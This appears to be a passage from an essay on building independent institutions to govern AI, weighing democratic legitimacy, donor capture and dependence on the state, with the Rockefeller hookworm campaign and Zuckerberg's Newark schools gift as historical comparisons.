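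Von Neumann rejected two sweeping solutions, which left only "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". The first was a ban on dangerous technologies, which he thought would fail because useful and harmful techniques were too closely related to separate. A ban would also need a worldwide authority, and a world able to create one would already have solved its international problems. The second was for people to give up war, but their revulsion at war after 1918 had lasted barely twenty years.

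Von Neumann still expected people to need new political forms, but he thought they could not predict these and that most first guesses would be wrong. Some of his own guesses were wrong, including that energy might be free within a few decades. His essay supports building new institutions but gives little support to any complete design drawn up in advance.

The institutions Watney proposes for AI include an accident investigator like the one for American air crashes, independent auditors, and a reserve of engineers with security clearances. A "frontier capabilities observatory" would use a lot of computing power to find out how dangerous the best models could become if misused, giving society more time to prepare. Watney also suggests chartering two or three organisations to pursue the same mission in different ways. If three organisations each had a 40% chance of success and their failures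 were unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 78%. With several organisations, different approaches can run at the same time when there is no time to try them in turn.

Policy often changes in sudden jumps, as when the United States created the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Watney wants tested ideas and draft laws ready for the next jump, with support from both parties so that a new administration does not dismantle the resulting reforms. Disputes about values would stay with democratic politics. Watney also proposes building some bodies outside government and attaching them to it later, so they would be separate only at the start. Watney's employer, Coefficient Giving, would probably fund some of these bodies, so its staff would help choose which institutions a future government inherited.

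The AI researcher Stephen Casper also expects no single decisive moment, but he emphasizes the state more. Engineers have made nuclear technology do almost exactly what its users want, yet nuclear war remains a danger because of the institutions that control the weapons. Casper expects the same problem with AI, so he would prioritize government capacity, transparency and disaster preparation. A commenter replied that the critical period will last a few decades at most, because much more intelligent successors will then be able to solve the problems people can't solve now. Even so, people would have to rely on their own institutions during those decades.

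### Nobody elected them

A common objection to independent institutions is that they would make public decisions without the public's permission. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, applies it to the "constitution" that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. Anthropic has published the document, and its researchers have shown that the public can help write one, but Abiri argues that publishing principles does not give them a democratic mandate and wants public institutions to decide what governs AI. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that fair procedures do not give a company the consent of the people it governs.

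Whether a body needs democratic authorisation depends on how much power it has. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) includes a scale for judging AI governance, which gives its lowest grade for legitimacy, "failing", to arrangements with something like a government's authority but no democratic authorisation. METR has no such authority, so it doesn't need to be elected, just as a newspaper doesn't. If every lab agreed to give METR a veto over new models, it would be making decisions for everyone, and the objection that it lacks democratic authorisation would apply in full.

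Foundations raise a similar problem because they spend so much. McKey (2025), in *A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming. Democracies Should Be Wary*, quotes Rob Reich calling them perhaps the most "unaccountable, nontransparent, peculiar" institutions in a democracy. But Reich also thinks they can be good for democracy, because they pay for things that most voters overlook, such as avant-garde art. Safety research that mainly benefits people not yet born would be another example.

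Donors can also share control. The essay *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* describes the American Fund for Public Service, which backed civil rights, birth control and labour strikes in the early twentieth century. Leaders of causes it supported, including W. E. B. Du Bois, helped to run it, and it spent only about $67,000 on its own operations in a decade. A board that included grant recipients would give them more say over AI philanthropy, though it still would not represent the public.

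Existing civil society may also be able to do more than large donors realize. Robinson (2026), in *We don’t need more Rosey robots*, disputes that philanthropy lacks ways to use the new AI money. Mutual aid, religious giving, remittances and informal networks already move billions of dollars a year. They could help people who lose their jobs to AI but could not test a frontier model.

### Donors, courts and dependence on the state

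Donors may also capture the institutions they fund, as some effective altruists fear Anthropic's shareholders will. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the Foundation has issued subpoenas, legal demands for evidence, to nonprofits that criticised it. They were issued in litigation over OpenAI's restructuring. Even a lawful demand can frighten a small charity that has to pay a lawyer to answer it.

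A regulator can come under the same kind of influence, and so can an independent body with a single large donor. Having several funders gives some protection. For example, testers could take money from taxpayers and several foundations, so that no single minister or billionaire could shut them down.

Independent institutions also need the state's protection. *Reflections* notes that three large sponsors of donor-advised funds stopped passing on gifts to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors hate groups, after the Justice Department indicted it over payments to informants. Since an accusation alone was enough to block those gifts, a government that disliked an AI safety group could do similar damage without passing a law. So independent institutions would give the least protection under a lawless government, when people would most want them.

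Winter and Bullock support private regulators in principle, but only if a competent public office oversees them, because private bodies cannot force anyone to comply. They also think clever corporate structures have "failed spectacularly" to make companies put the public first. This criticism is fair for OpenAI's abandoned profit cap but a little harsh for Anthropic's trust, which has not yet faced a public test.

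Private bodies might weaken the public ones they stand in for. If donors paid for a good private testing centre, Congress could decide that CAISI no longer needed $84 million a year. The centre could also offer higher salaries and hire CAISI's best staff. Nobody has measured whether this is happening in AI, and private bodies could instead strengthen public ones. METR's work, for example, may show legislators what good testing looks like and train people who later join the government. Donors could reduce the risk by lending staff to public agencies and by lobbying for public budgets where the law allows it.

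### When there may be no second attempt

The main reply to Goldstein and Salib is that democracies may not have time to correct their mistakes. Suppose voters take a year to notice that an AI policy is failing, wait two years for an election, and then wait another year for the new government to change the law. The correction takes four years, which is too late if the transition takes three. Officials with standing powers, such as those in Hadfield's proposed register, could act much sooner, which is a strong argument for Winter and Bullock's preparations.

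Some mistakes cannot be corrected. If a company releases a dangerous model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies, even if voters demand it. Goldstein and Salib address a related worry, that AI could lock in one set of values for ever. They point out that this would require a single institution with uncontested economic and military power, that no such institution has ever existed, and that elections, rights and the separation of powers exist to prevent one. Their argument answers the fear of permanent dictatorship better than the fear of an accident, which could happen without a dominant institution.

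Independent institutions would not necessarily do better. New private bodies also need time to find staff and earn trust, and a bad rule in their charters may be harder to change than a bad law. Private bodies are clearly faster only where a government is unwilling to start, as the United States has been with CAISI's budget.

### Hookworm and the Newark schools

Governments have sometimes taken over work that private institutions began. In 1909 Rockefeller gave $1 million to fight hookworm, a parasite that enters the body through bare feet and causes anaemia. About 40% of children in the American South had it. The Rockefeller Sanitary Commission could pay doctors but could not make anyone take medicine or build a latrine, so it worked through the health boards of eleven states. It paid for officials inside them and asked counties to contribute to travelling clinics.

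The clinics had treated more than 400,000 people when the commission closed in 1914. State and county health departments continued the work, and a later Rockefeller programme helped counties set up permanent departments that local taxpayers increasingly paid for. This is close to the sequence Watney has in mind.

The campaign did not eradicate hookworm, because many people caught it again. The economist Hoyt Bleakley found that schooling later improved most where the disease had been most common. But the researcher David Roodman reanalysed the data and found that those places had begun catching up before the campaign. The example is therefore better evidence that governments can absorb a private programme than that this one transformed the South. Fighting hookworm was also easier than slowing down AI, because no company was making money from the disease.

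A gift to the schools of Newark, New Jersey, went much worse. In 2010 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, promised $100 million to transform them. According to *Reflections*, local people first heard about it on Oprah Winfrey's television show and had little part in the plan, which relied on expensive consultants, failed to improve results and caused turmoil. The claim about results is disputed. A 2017 study led by Harvard researchers, with funding from Zuckerberg's own philanthropy, found that pupils' progress in English had improved by the fifth year, while progress in maths had not changed significantly. The political failure is clearer, since Newark elected Ras Baraka, a prominent critic of the plan, as mayor in 2014.

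Rockefeller's commission worked with public bodies that could continue its work after it left, whereas Zuckerberg's plan lost the support of the people who would have had to sustain it. Anyone who builds an AI institution outside government and hopes to hand it over will also need a public body able to take it over. Britain already has one, and Germany decided to create its own AI security institute in June 2026, according to LawAI (2026). In the United States, CAISI would first need a permanent leader and enough money to employ the institution's staff.
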